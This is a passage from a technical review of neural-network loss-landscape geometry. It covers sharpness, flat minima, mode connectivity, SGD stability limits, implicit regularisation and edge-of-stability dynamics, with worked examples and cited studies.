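Let u be a direction of length one. The curvature of the loss along u is

uᵀHu = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²

where H is the Hessian, the λs are its eigenvalues, and cₖ is the component of u along the k-th eigenvector. The squares of the components add up to one. For a random direction each of them averages 1/n, so the expected curvature is the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights.

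Suppose a minimum has a million weights, with one eigenvalue of 1,000 and all the others zero. The expected curvature along a random direction is 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. Trying more directions hardly helps, since only about one in a hundred has a curvature above 0.0066. A second minimum, whose million eigenvalues all equal 0.001, would look almost the same in a slice, although its sharpness is a million times lower. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness is above 200, so it can settle at the second minimum but not at the first.

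A random slice therefore gives a rough picture of the trace but a poor one of the largest eigenvalue. Filter normalisation changes the weighting of the average, but the slice still shows the largest eigenvalue poorly. Minima in real networks resemble the first minimum more than the second, since they have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss on a random plane through one of their solutions as a control, and it barely varied.

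Li and colleagues point out that, because of the same averaging, a smooth bowl in a plot shows only that upward curvature dominates on average. The surface may still curve downwards in some directions. They checked for this by computing the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues at points across their plots. In the regions that looked like bowls, the negative eigenvalues were small compared with the positive ones, so the slices had not missed any major downward curvature. This supports what the plots show about smoothness, but it doesn't make a slice a measurement of sharpness.

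A random slice can miss a steep direction in practice. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted the reward earned by reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, against the agents' weights. In some tasks, including control of a simulated hopping robot, the reward changed gradually along a filter-normalised random direction but fell sharply along the gradient, the direction the optimiser follows.

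The contrast is even stronger in language models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and moved the weights in random directions. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed level up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction they could find, every score collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. For one model and one benchmark, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the score intact at a given distance, so a plot made from a few random directions would very probably miss the worst one. The scores stay level partly because the tests count each answer as right or wrong. When they used likelihoods instead, the surface was smooth, with no sharp-edged basin.

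### Batch size in language-model training

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, used random slices to study the effect of batch size in transformers. They trained models with 170 million weights on web text, using five batch sizes from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each run made 20,480 updates. Smaller batches led to wider basins, as the hypothesis predicts, but larger batches led to deeper basins and a lower loss on held-out text, so the model with the flattest solution performed worst.

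This does not refute the second link, from flatness to generalisation. All batch sizes had the same number of updates, so the largest used about 160 billion tokens of text and the smallest about 10 billion. For a given amount of text, the small batches learned faster. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish their setting from the classic one, in which a network fits its training data completely and the question is which of many perfect fits it found. A language model in pre-training is still lowering its training loss, and a deeper basin matters more than a wider one.

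Their evidence on width also has a gap. They used random directions without filter normalisation and trained with weight decay. Equal numbers of updates remove the imbalance that made the VGG-9 plots misleading, but the weights could still differ in size for other reasons.

The choice of direction may also affect pictures of how the surface changes over time. In the random slices of Zhou and colleagues, the basin widened from early in training. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) instead plots the loss along the direction of the weight updates. In those plots, the surface became sharper until the loss began to fall more slowly, then flattened considerably, most of all in larger models.

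### Minima built to generalise badly

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that fits its training data perfectly but fails on new data, which limits what researchers can learn by comparing trained networks. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) built such networks on purpose by adding a second term to the training loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples from the same source. A large network can satisfy both terms at once, so training reaches a minimum of the original training loss that generalises badly.

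They did this with a ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers. The normally trained network and the sabotaged one started from the same weights, used the same settings, and both reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was 97.1% for the normal network and 28.2% for the sabotaged one, whose minimum was much sharper in filter-normalised slices. A two-dimensional toy problem shows why it is sharper. The bad network's decision boundary wraps tightly around individual training points, so a slight change to the weights moves some of them to the wrong side.

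Huang and colleagues then estimated the volume of each basin, defined as the region around the minimum where the loss stays below 0.1. They measured the distance r to the edge in 3,000 random directions and used

V = ωₙ · E[rⁿ]

where n is the number of weights, ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius one in n dimensions, and E denotes the average over directions. The good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones. That number sounds less extreme once one considers the exponent. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin only 9% wider in every direction is already 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

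They argue that any optimiser is therefore very unlikely to land in a bad basin by accident. In support, they trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 13 different optimisers, and every resulting network generalised far better than a linear model with about as many coefficients as the ResNet they had tested. If they are right, most of the preference for flat minima comes from the shape of the loss surface, and the step size can only adjust that preference.

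The volume estimates are crude. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025, not the similarly titled 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues) notes that the method counts only points reachable in a straight line from the minimum, and that a few random directions lying along flat axes can make a small basin look large. It still defends the method where basins differ in volume by more than these errors. Huang and colleagues themselves ask how volume should be defined when rescaling can stretch the space.

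The experiment shows that very bad minima exist and that the ones it found were sharp. It is less informative about the dispute over batch size and step size, where the competing solutions differ by a few points of accuracy and were not deliberately trained to generalise badly.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

In 2018 two groups independently found that the barriers in line plots appear mostly because the path between the networks is straight. One group, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, trained two networks from different starting weights and joined them by a path with a single bend (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*). They placed the bend halfway between the networks, then repeatedly picked a random point on the path, computed the gradient of the loss there, and moved the bend to reduce the loss. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, test error was 24.4%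 at the ends and peaked at 98.8% on the straight line, compared with 26.1% on the bent path.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues linked minima with a chain of many points and moved each point downhill, at right angles to the chain. In a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, the training loss was 0.0008 at the minima and 0.0046 at the highest point on the path between them, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. Barriers were higher in small, shallow networks and nearly vanished in deep, wide ones. They concluded that minima are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues extended the result from paths to regions with several dimensions.

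Rescaling symmetry alone would create some paths of this kind, like the hyperbola in the a·b·x network, but it does not account for these. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of the path and a network partway along it. The average did better than either network alone, which could not happen if both computed the same function.

The results cover solutions that training typically finds, not all minima. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) gives an example of a two-layer network in which some of the best solutions have no low-loss path between them. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes the earlier path-finding methods as unreliable and proposes one that works layer by layer. But the basic finding has held up in networks that solve physical equations. *Visualizing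 the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a high barrier on the straight line between two solutions and a curved path between them with no rise in loss.

The paths most relevant to the hypothesis are those found by Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 using SGD with batches of 100, then connected it to a network trained with batches of 4,000 and to another trained with Adam. Every network along each path was almost as accurate as the two at its ends. The small-batch and large-batch solutions therefore belonged to one connected region, although line plots show them as two separate valleys.

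The distinction between sharp and flat still holds, but it can apply to different parts of the same valley, which can be wide in one place and narrow in another, like the hyperbola in the a·b·x network. An optimiser might therefore reach a flatter solution by drifting along the valley floor. It would not need noise to push it over a barrier, as Keskar and colleagues supposed it did. The paths show that such a route exists, but not that optimisers take it. Gotmare and colleagues found theirs by optimising the path itself, not by following a network as it trained.

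## Theory: which minima a given step size can settle in

Instability is the simplest candidate for what pushes an optimiser from the sharp part of a valley to a flatter part. If gradient descent takes steps that are too large for a sharp minimum, it overshoots the minimum and cannot settle there.

### The stability limit

Close to a minimum, the loss along one eigenvector of the Hessian is approximately ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a step of gradient descent gives

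x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be positive and below 2/η. With η = 0.5, the limit is 4. A curvature of 1 gives a factor of 0.5, so the distance halves at each step. A curvature of 3 gives −0.5, so each step crosses to the other side of the minimum but lands half as far away. A curvature of 5 gives −1.5, so each step crosses the minimum and lands further away than the last.

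With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian. A single eigenvalue above 2/η makes a minimum unstable, however flat the other directions are, so the largest eigenvalue is the right measure of sharpness for gradient descent.

The limit determines which minima are stable, but it doesn't predict which of them gradient descent will reach. At η = 0.5, for example, minima with sharpness 1 and 3.9 are both stable. The limit also relies on the quadratic approximation, which fails for cross-entropy because that loss keeps falling as the network's predictions become more confident, and its Hessian vanishes as the loss approaches zero. For this reason, *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) used squared error in its experiments.

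### Sliding along the hyperbola

In the a·b·x network, the sharpness of a minimum is a² + b². With η = 0.5, training cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 4, so on the positive branch of the hyperbola it can settle only where a is between about 0.52 and 1.93. Raising η narrows this range. Above η = 1, training cannot settle at any minimum, because even the flattest has sharpness 2. All these minima give the same function, so they have the same test error.

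Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, ran gradient descent on a network of this kind, starting next to a minimum that was too sharp. It moved along the valley until it reached a flat enough point, with and without momentum. The algebra of one update explains why. If e = ab − 1 is the error in the output, a step of gradient descent changes the imbalance between the weights by

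a² − b² ← (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²)

Infinitely small steps would leave the imbalance unchanged. Finite steps shrink it whenever the error is nonzero and not enormous, and on the hyperbola a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum. Suppose training starts at a = 2.2, b = 0.45 with η = 0.5. The error is only −0.01, but the nearby minimum has a sharpness of about 5. The error changes sign at every step and at first grows in size by about half each time. After twelve steps it is close to −1, and the imbalance has fallen from 4.6 to 3.3. The error then shrinks towards zero, and training settles near a = 1.58, b = 0.63, where the sharpness is 2.9. Training reached this flatter minimum without noise and without crossing a barrier into another valley. The final sharpness is well below the limit of 2/η = 4, so the limit caps the final sharpness but does not predict its value.

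Mulayoff and Michaeli also found that depth lowers the largest usable step size. For a product of m weights with a target of 1, the flattest minimum has sharpness m under the loss used here. A chain of ten weights therefore needs a step size below 0.2.

### How batches tighten the limit

SGD uses a different batch at each step, and the curvature can differ from batch to batch. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with one weight x and two training examples. The loss on the first example is the smaller of x² and 0.1(x − 1)², and the loss on the second is the smaller of x² and 1.9(x − 1)². The average loss has minima at x = 0 and x = 1, both with curvature 2. Gradient descent with η = 0.7 can stay at either minimum.

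SGD with one example per step can stay only at x = 0. At x = 1, the first example has curvature 0.2, so a step on it multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.86. The second has curvature 3.8, so a step on it multiplies the displacement by −1.66. One step on each leaves SGD 1.43 times as far from the minimum. At x = 0, both examples have curvature 2, so each step multiplies the displacement by −0.4. When Wu and colleagues started SGD right beside x = 1, it always ended at x = 0.

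For one weight in general, let h be the average curvature over the examples and s its standard deviation, which they call non-uniformity. If the batch size B is much smaller than the training set, a step multiplies the average squared distance by (1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B. Requiring this to be at most 1 gives

h + s²/(Bh) ≤ 2/η

Gradient descent with step size η needs only h ≤ 2/η to settle in a minimum. The extra term in the stochastic condition comes from batch noise, and it vanishes when all examples have the same curvature. When h is far below 2/η, the condition reduces to s² ≤ 2hB/η, which depends on the step size and the batch size B only through their ratio. When h is closer to 2/η, the ratio alone no longer determines the condition.

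For models with many weights, Wu and colleagues give a matrix version of this condition. Meeting it guarantees stability, but a minimum that violates it may still be stable. Any minimum that meets it has sharpness of at most 2/η and non-uniformity of at most about √B/η. A larger step size lowers both limits, while a smaller batch lowers only the second.

In a test of the second limit, on non-uniformity, gradient descent with η = 0.1 trained small networks to fit a set of clothing images, some with random labels. It reached a solution with sharpness 19.9 and non-uniformity 51.7. At that step size, the limit is 10 for batches of 1, 20 for batches of 4 and 100 for batches of 100. As predicted, SGD started from this solution moved away from it with batches of 1 or 4 and stayed there with batches of 100.

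Smaller batches also led to lower sharpness in Wu and colleagues' experiments, which the two limits do not explain. They point out that sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional in all three types of network they tried, so an optimiser that avoids one also avoids the other. They observed this relationship in trained networks and did not derive it from their theory.

### A limit on the trace

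Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, obtained a limit that needs no such correlation. They assume squared error, a single output, batches of one example, and a network that fits every training example exactly. Under those conditions, a minimum is stable for SGD only if

trace of the Hessian ≤ 2/η

This is stricter than the limit for gradient descent, which applies only to the largest eigenvalue.

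For the proof, let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to the weights. At an exact fit, the Hessian of that example's loss has a single non-zero eigenvalue, ‖gᵢ‖², and the trace of the full Hessian is the average of these values. If the weights are displaced from the minimum in a random direction, a step on example i changes the expected squared distance from the minimum in proportion to −2η‖gᵢ‖² + η²‖gᵢ‖⁴. For this distance not to grow on average over the examples, the average of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ must be at most 2/η times the average of ‖gᵢ‖². The average of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ is also at least the square of the average of ‖gᵢ‖², so the trace is at most 2/η.

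SGD can have a much stricter stability limit than gradient descent. Suppose there are 300 examples whose gradients gᵢ are all perpendicular to one another, each with ‖gᵢ‖² = c. Averaging over the examples gives the full Hessian 300 eigenvalues of c/300, so gradient descent is stable for c up to 600/η. When SGD takes a step on a single example, the curvature in that example's direction is c, so SGD is stable only for c up to 2/η.

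Wu and Su tested the limit on a network that adds the outputs of 1,000 copies of the a·b·x network, one for each input. As they raised the step size, the trace of the SGD solutions fell and stayed close to 2/η, but the largest eigenvalue hardly changed, so whether the solutions became flatter depended on the measure. SGD also brought a² and b² close to each other in each copy, however unequal they were at the start, whereas gradient descent did not remove the imbalance. The limit for gradient descent restricts only the sharpest copy, while the limit for SGD restricts the trace, which sums over all the copies.

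Stability does not explain all of their experimental results. In a two-layer network with 10,100 weights, the trace fell throughout training, including long before SGD was close to a minimum. For periods when SGD moves around at low loss without converging, they prove a weaker limit, also proportional to 1/η, on the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

### Gradient noise as a temperature

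When a network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so the gradient noise is zero too. SGD started exactly there would never move, so the stability argument concerns what happens after a small displacement. A formal version of the idea that noise pushes the weights out of narrow basins borrows from physics and treats gradient noise as thermal noise.

It replaces the separate updates of SGD with continuous motion under random forces:

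dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) · C(w)^½ dW

Time t advances by η with every update, C is the covariance of the single-example gradients, and dW is random noise of standard size. According to *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), averages computed from such an equation over a fixed stretch of training time differ from the optimiser's own averages by at most an amount that shrinks with η. The equation therefore approximates the optimiser's average behaviour when steps are small, not single runs.

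If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, the weights would eventually settle into a fixed distribution with probability density proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where the temperature T is proportional to η/B. The weights would spend more time in a wide basin than in an equally deep narrow one, because the wide basin has more volume at low loss. For example, a model with a single weight and two equally deep basins, with curvatures of 1 and 100, would spend ten times as long in the flatter basin.

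That factor of ten is the same at every temperature. In this version of the account, the ratio η/B, and so the step size, affects the final preference only when the two minima differ in training loss. Suppose the loss at the sharp minimum is lower by 0.05. At T = 0.01, the weights spend about 15 times as long in the sharp basin as in the flat one, while at T = 0.05 they spend nearly four times as long in the flat basin.

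Temperature has a much stronger effect on how quickly the weights leave a basin. With uniform noise, the expected time to cross a barrier of height ΔL grows as exp(ΔL/T), so if the barrier is 20 times the temperature, doubling η/B shortens the wait by a factor of about 22,000. This time depends mainly on the barrier's height and only weakly on the basin's width, so the noise must be stronger in sharp basins to drive training out of them in particular. To derive their result about η/B in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017), Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore assumed a link between the covariance of the gradients and the Hessian. Luo and Wang tested the resulting relation numerically in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (2020) and concluded that it may not hold beyond the special case it was derived for.

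### Where the analogy with heat fails

At any point, the noise in SGD is a combination of the gradients of single examples, so with 50,000 examples and a million weights, at least 950,000 directions receive no noise. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) calls the noise in networks with more weights than examples highly degenerate, and notes that an earlier analysis of non-convex losses assumed noise in every direction.

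Some of this unevenness in the noise supports the case for flat minima. Huang and Deng describe evidence that the noise is often strongest along the steepest directions of the loss, where it does most to destabilise a sharp minimum. But the usual argument for this alignment approximates the Hessian with a matrix built from single-example gradients, and they warn that this approximation can be poor in practice.

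The strength of the noise also varies from place to place. With squared error, its variance is roughly proportional to the loss, so the temperature falls with the loss and reaches zero at an exact fit. The exponent ΔL/T then becomes a sum of small changes in loss, each divided by the local temperature, and the total depends on the difference in the logarithm of the loss. Huang and Deng cite a result of this kind by Mori and colleagues, in which the escape rate follows a power law in the step size instead of an exponential. The rate also depends on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues, so flatness affects escape in a way that the uniform-noise formula omits.

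Researchers also disagree about how the kicks are distributed. If the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that very large kicks are common enough, the weights can jump out of a basin in a single step, and the escape time depends mainly on the basin's width. Some studies report heavy tails, while others attribute them to noise that varies with the weights or to the uneven frequencies of words in text. Uneven noise also generally keeps the weights from settling into the simple exponential distribution, because they can keep circulating after the loss has levelled off.

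Ahmed and colleagues, who rely on the continuous limit, state that it requires the batch size B to grow without bound as the step size η shrinks towards zero, and that neither happens in practice. The equation also assumes that each batch is an independent random draw. Most practitioners instead shuffle the data and use every example once per epoch, so an example that pushes the weights one way in one batch cannot do so again until the next epoch.

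### The penalty hidden in finite steps

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that with shuffled data, the noise cancels over an epoch to first order in η. The remaining second-order effect includes a systematic drift, so they studied SGD's average path rather than its randomness.

The method is easiest to follow for full batches, which Barrett and Dherin had already analysed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). Gradient flow curves as it descends, because the gradient changes along the way. After a time η it has moved by

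−η∇L + ½η²H∇L

plus smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. Gradient descent moves by −η∇L, since it uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step. It lacks the second term. Because H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², gradient descent moves as gradient flow would on a slightly different loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Finite steps therefore act like a penalty on steep slopes. The error per step is of order η³ for gradient flow on the modified loss, compared with η² for gradient flow on the original loss.

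For SGD, Smith and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a whole epoch. Each batch gradient is computed at a point that the earlier batches have already shifted, which produces a correction for every pair of different batches. Gradient flow on the full loss also contains the terms that pair each batch with itself. SGD lacks those, and their absence gives the modified loss

L + (η/4) · E‖∇L_B‖²

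where ∇L_B is the gradient on one batch and E is the average over batches. The expected squared batch gradient is the squared full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients, so SGD has an additional penalty on places where the batches disagree. For small batches, that part is proportional to η/B. The ratio thus turns up again, this time without any appeal to temperature.

For the a·b·x network with its single example, the penalty is (η/4)(a² + b²)(ab − 1)². It is zero everywhere on the hyperbola, so it does not favour one minimum over another. Away from the hyperbola, it is smaller for balanced weights at any given output error, so it pulls a and b together as the loss falls. This pull matches the shrinking factor 1 − η²e² found earlier. Likewise, when any network fits all its examples exactly, all its batch gradients are zero, so the penalty is zero at every such minimum and can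 only influence which one training reaches.

This account does not work for large steps. On the quadratic ½λx² with ηλ = 0.2, each gradient descent step multiplies x by 0.80. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies x by 0.819 and the modified flow by 0.803, which is much closer. With ηλ = 3, each gradient descent step multiplies x by −2, so the iterates diverge, while the modified flow predicts rapid convergence. The penalty cannot reproduce the 2/η limit because a smooth downhill flow never overshoots the minimum.

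The requirement is stricter for SGD, because η times the number of batches in an epoch must be small. With 50,000 images, batches of 128 and η = 0.1, that product is about 39. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme, but note that earlier theories neglected even more. When they added the penalty to the loss and trained with a small step size, the network matched the test accuracy reached with larger step sizes. The penalty alone can therefore reproduce some of the effect of large steps, even if the derivation doesn't strictly cover them. Wu and Su object that the modified loss is accurate only for a limited time, whereas the final minimum depends on long-run behaviour. The result also depends on the optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that the corresponding term for Adam involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components and typically hinders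 the reduction of that sum.

### When steady gradients mean a sharper minimum

Batch gradients are not zero at a minimum if the labels contain noise that the network cannot fit. The penalty then varies between minima and can move the weights along the valley floor.

Suppose the target in the a·b·x network is 1 + σ or 1 − σ at random. On the hyperbola, the expected squared gradient is σ²(a² + b²), the noise variance times the sharpness, so the gradients vary least at the flattest minima. The noise also keeps the error from staying at zero, so the imbalance a² − b² keeps shrinking. With η = σ = 0.1, it halves within 7,000 steps. SGD ends near a = b = 1 (or a = b = −1) even when η is so small that the stability limit excludes almost no minima.

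Xu and colleagues show that this agreement between steadiness and flatness depends on the network having one output, or equal noise in all its outputs. They assume that SGD minimises the modified loss, rather than solving for its motion, and let η approach zero to find the minima with the smallest expected squared gradient for a deep linear network. These minima all have the same Hessian eigenvalues, whatever the starting weights, so training must increase sharpness if it starts at a flatter point and reduce it if it starts at a sharper one.

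A network with two layers is enough to show the effect of unequal noise. Let it copy two independent inputs to two outputs through two hidden units, using weights a₁ and b₁ for the first input and a₂ and b₂ for the second. The formula of Xu and colleagues gives these values:

| Noisier output's standard deviation, relative to the quieter one's | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace at the minimum with the steadiest gradients | 8 | 18.7 | 146 |
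| Trace at the flattest minimum | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the last column, where the second output is the quiet one, the steadiest solution has a₂ ≈ 0.12 and b₂ ≈ 8.4. The large b₂ adds little noise to the gradients, because it amplifies only the quiet output's noise. The small a₂ reduces gradient noise a lot, because hidden unit 2 also connects to the noisy output. That connection's weight is zero, but its gradient is the noise multiplied by the unit's activity, which a small a₂ shrinks. The product a₂b₂ is still 1, so the network computes the same function as the flattest solution, but at a much sharper minimum. If the noise ratio can be arbitrarily large, so can the trace.

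This helps reconcile the result with earlier theory in which label noise led to flat minima. According to Xu and colleagues, those studies considered only one output, so the noise could not differ between outputs.

Their experiments support the direction of the effect in small models. In a three-layer linear network, unequal noise made SGD solutions sharper over time, and switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the change, which points to batch noise as the cause. In every nonlinear model they tested, unequal noise gave a sharper solution than equal noise, with squared error and with cross-entropy. These models were two-layer rectifier networks (one trained on MNIST), a recurrent network, and a transformer with one attention layer and sequences of four items. Sharpness levelled off at the highest noise ratios, which they attribute to training runs too short to reach the sharpest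 minima.

In all these tests the researchers injected the noise themselves, and often made it a hundred times stronger in some outputs than in others. They suggest that ordinary text has a similar imbalance, because words such as "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs, and that this might explain why transformers become sharper during training. They did not test this on a language model, so the size of the effect with natural data is unknown.

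Xu and colleagues acknowledge that larger steps may also suppress it, since their theory keeps only the leading effect of a small η. The stability limit gives a definite reason to expect this. The solution with a trace of 146 has a largest eigenvalue of about 72, so SGD can settle there only if η is below 0.028. With η = 0.1, the stability limit on the largest eigenvalue is 20, so SGD has to settle somewhere flatter, even though its gradients will fluctuate more.

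## Curvature recorded during training

The a·b·x network settled well below its stability limit of 2/η, but larger networks tend to finish much closer to theirs. When Wu and colleagues used η = 0.1, their network ended at a sharpness of 19.9, just below the limit of 20. Researchers found the reason by recording the largest Hessian eigenvalue throughout training instead of only at the end.

### Rising sharpness and the plateau at 2/η

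Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used full-batch gradient descent in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared error and a step size of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly, but it never reached its limit of 600. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening.

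A larger step size stops the rise in sharpness early. With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, and after about 215 steps the training loss spiked. Training had reached the edge of stability, where the loss kept falling over the long run, with many brief rises, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it.

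In another run, the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. Only the step size had changed, so this is the most direct evidence so far that step size controls curvature. It also suggests that training drifts towards sharper regions by itself and that a large step size stops the drift sooner.

In many of their networks, runs with different step sizes followed the same path at different speeds, and each run left the path where the sharpness reached the limit for its step size. This explains why Matveev and colleagues found a critical step size below which the step size hardly mattered.

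When Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow in a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the stability limit of 2/η throughout, gradient descent would need a step size η under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. Any practical step size therefore lets this network's sharpness reach the limit.

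The same pattern appeared in eleven small architectures with two loss functions, in deep linear networks, and in a transformer learning to predict Wikipedia text. Momentum changes the level at which sharpness plateaus but not the pattern. With η = 0.01 and a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the limit on sharpness is 380 for Polyak momentum, the most common form, and 136 for Nesterov momentum. Sharpening is weaker in very wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the end of training.

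Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that it happens only if a model would stabilise at a higher sharpness than it started with and the step size leaves room for a rise. Xu and colleagues suggested that unequal noise in text might make transformers sharper during training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues' transformer became sharper without any batch noise.

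### Why training does not diverge

On a quadratic loss, a sharpness above 2/η makes the bouncing grow for ever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained what stops it in a neural network. Let the weights be displaced by a distance x along the sharpest direction u from a point w on the valley floor, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

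The first term is the ordinary gradient on the valley floor. The second causes the bouncing. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the quadratic approximation leaves out. It points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the third term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. This push does not depend on the sign of x, so it acts in the same direction on both sides of the valley.

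Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two updates:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. In one of their runs η was 0.02, which puts the limit at 100, and the sharpness reached it after about 2,200 steps. The cycle then has four stages:

1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step and passes 100.
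2. Above the limit, the bouncing grows. At a sharpness of 105, x changes sign and grows by 10% at each step.
3. Once x exceeds √(2α/β), the third-order push is stronger than progressive sharpening, and the sharpness falls.
4. Below the limit, the bouncing dies down. At a sharpness of 95, x shrinks by 10% per step. When it is small enough, the sharpness starts to rise again.

The a·b·x network has the same feedback, since its shrinking factor of 1 − η²e² also depends on the square of the oscillation. But a network hovers at the limit only while progressive sharpening continues. Once the a·b·x network is on its hyperbola, nothing pushes it back towards sharper points, so it settled well below the limit.

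Over many cycles, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that it stays near this constrained path for a limited number of steps. Their equations also tracked the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. The proof assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one eigenvalue to reach 2/η. In practice, several eigenvalues reach it one after another, and the motion becomes much more erratic.

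Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jastrzębski and colleagues (2019) ran SGD with all movement along the sharpest direction removed. The sharpness rose further than usual, which is also evidence that the bouncing holds it down.

### Predicting the average path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the erratic details by averaging over the bounces. The term xSu averages to zero, because x is positive as often as negative, but ½x²∇S does not. This gives a smooth path, the central flow:

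dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². They do not fit σ² to the data. Only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η while progressive sharpening pushes it up, and that value is 2α/β, the same amplitude at which Damian and colleagues' two updates balance. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix takes the place of σ². When none is, the extra term vanishes and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

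The prediction was tested on a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while gradient flow moved steadily away from them. The central flow also predicted the smoothed training loss and the average size of the bounces along each of three unstable directions. The smoothed loss exceeds the loss on the valley floor by σ²/η for each such direction, because the weights bounce between the valley walls.

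The central flow was similarly accurate for other architectures, but less so at very large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. Errors were also more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. Still, the central flow does much better than the penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² discussed earlier. Below the limit, gradient flow with that penalty matched gradient descent slightly better than plain gradient flow did. The penalised flow failed at the edge of stability, where most of the gap between gradient descent and plain gradient flow arises.

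In the central flow, the step size sets the speed of training and the highest sharpness that training can reach. Only the sharpness limit changes the path. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) uses a related method, which follows the midpoint of two consecutive steps and the distance between them, and extends it to momentum and Adam.

### A jump at the start of training

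In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) found that if the step size is too large even for the starting weights, the curvature can fall within the first few steps rather than gradually approaching the edge. The loss rises sharply during these steps. They call this the catapult effect.

They could solve it in a model that adds up n copies of the a·b·x network, each with its own weights, and divides the total by √n. The only training example has input 1 and target 0. Let f be the output and λ the sum of all the squared weights divided by n, which is the curvature once the model fits the example. One step of gradient descent gives exactly

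f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

If ηλ starts below 2, the output shrinks to zero and the curvature λ barely changes. If ηλ starts between 2 and 4, the output grows at first, but each update lowers λ, and by more when the output is larger. λ falls until ηλ is below 2, and training then converges. If ηλ starts above 4, the output and λ both grow and training diverges.

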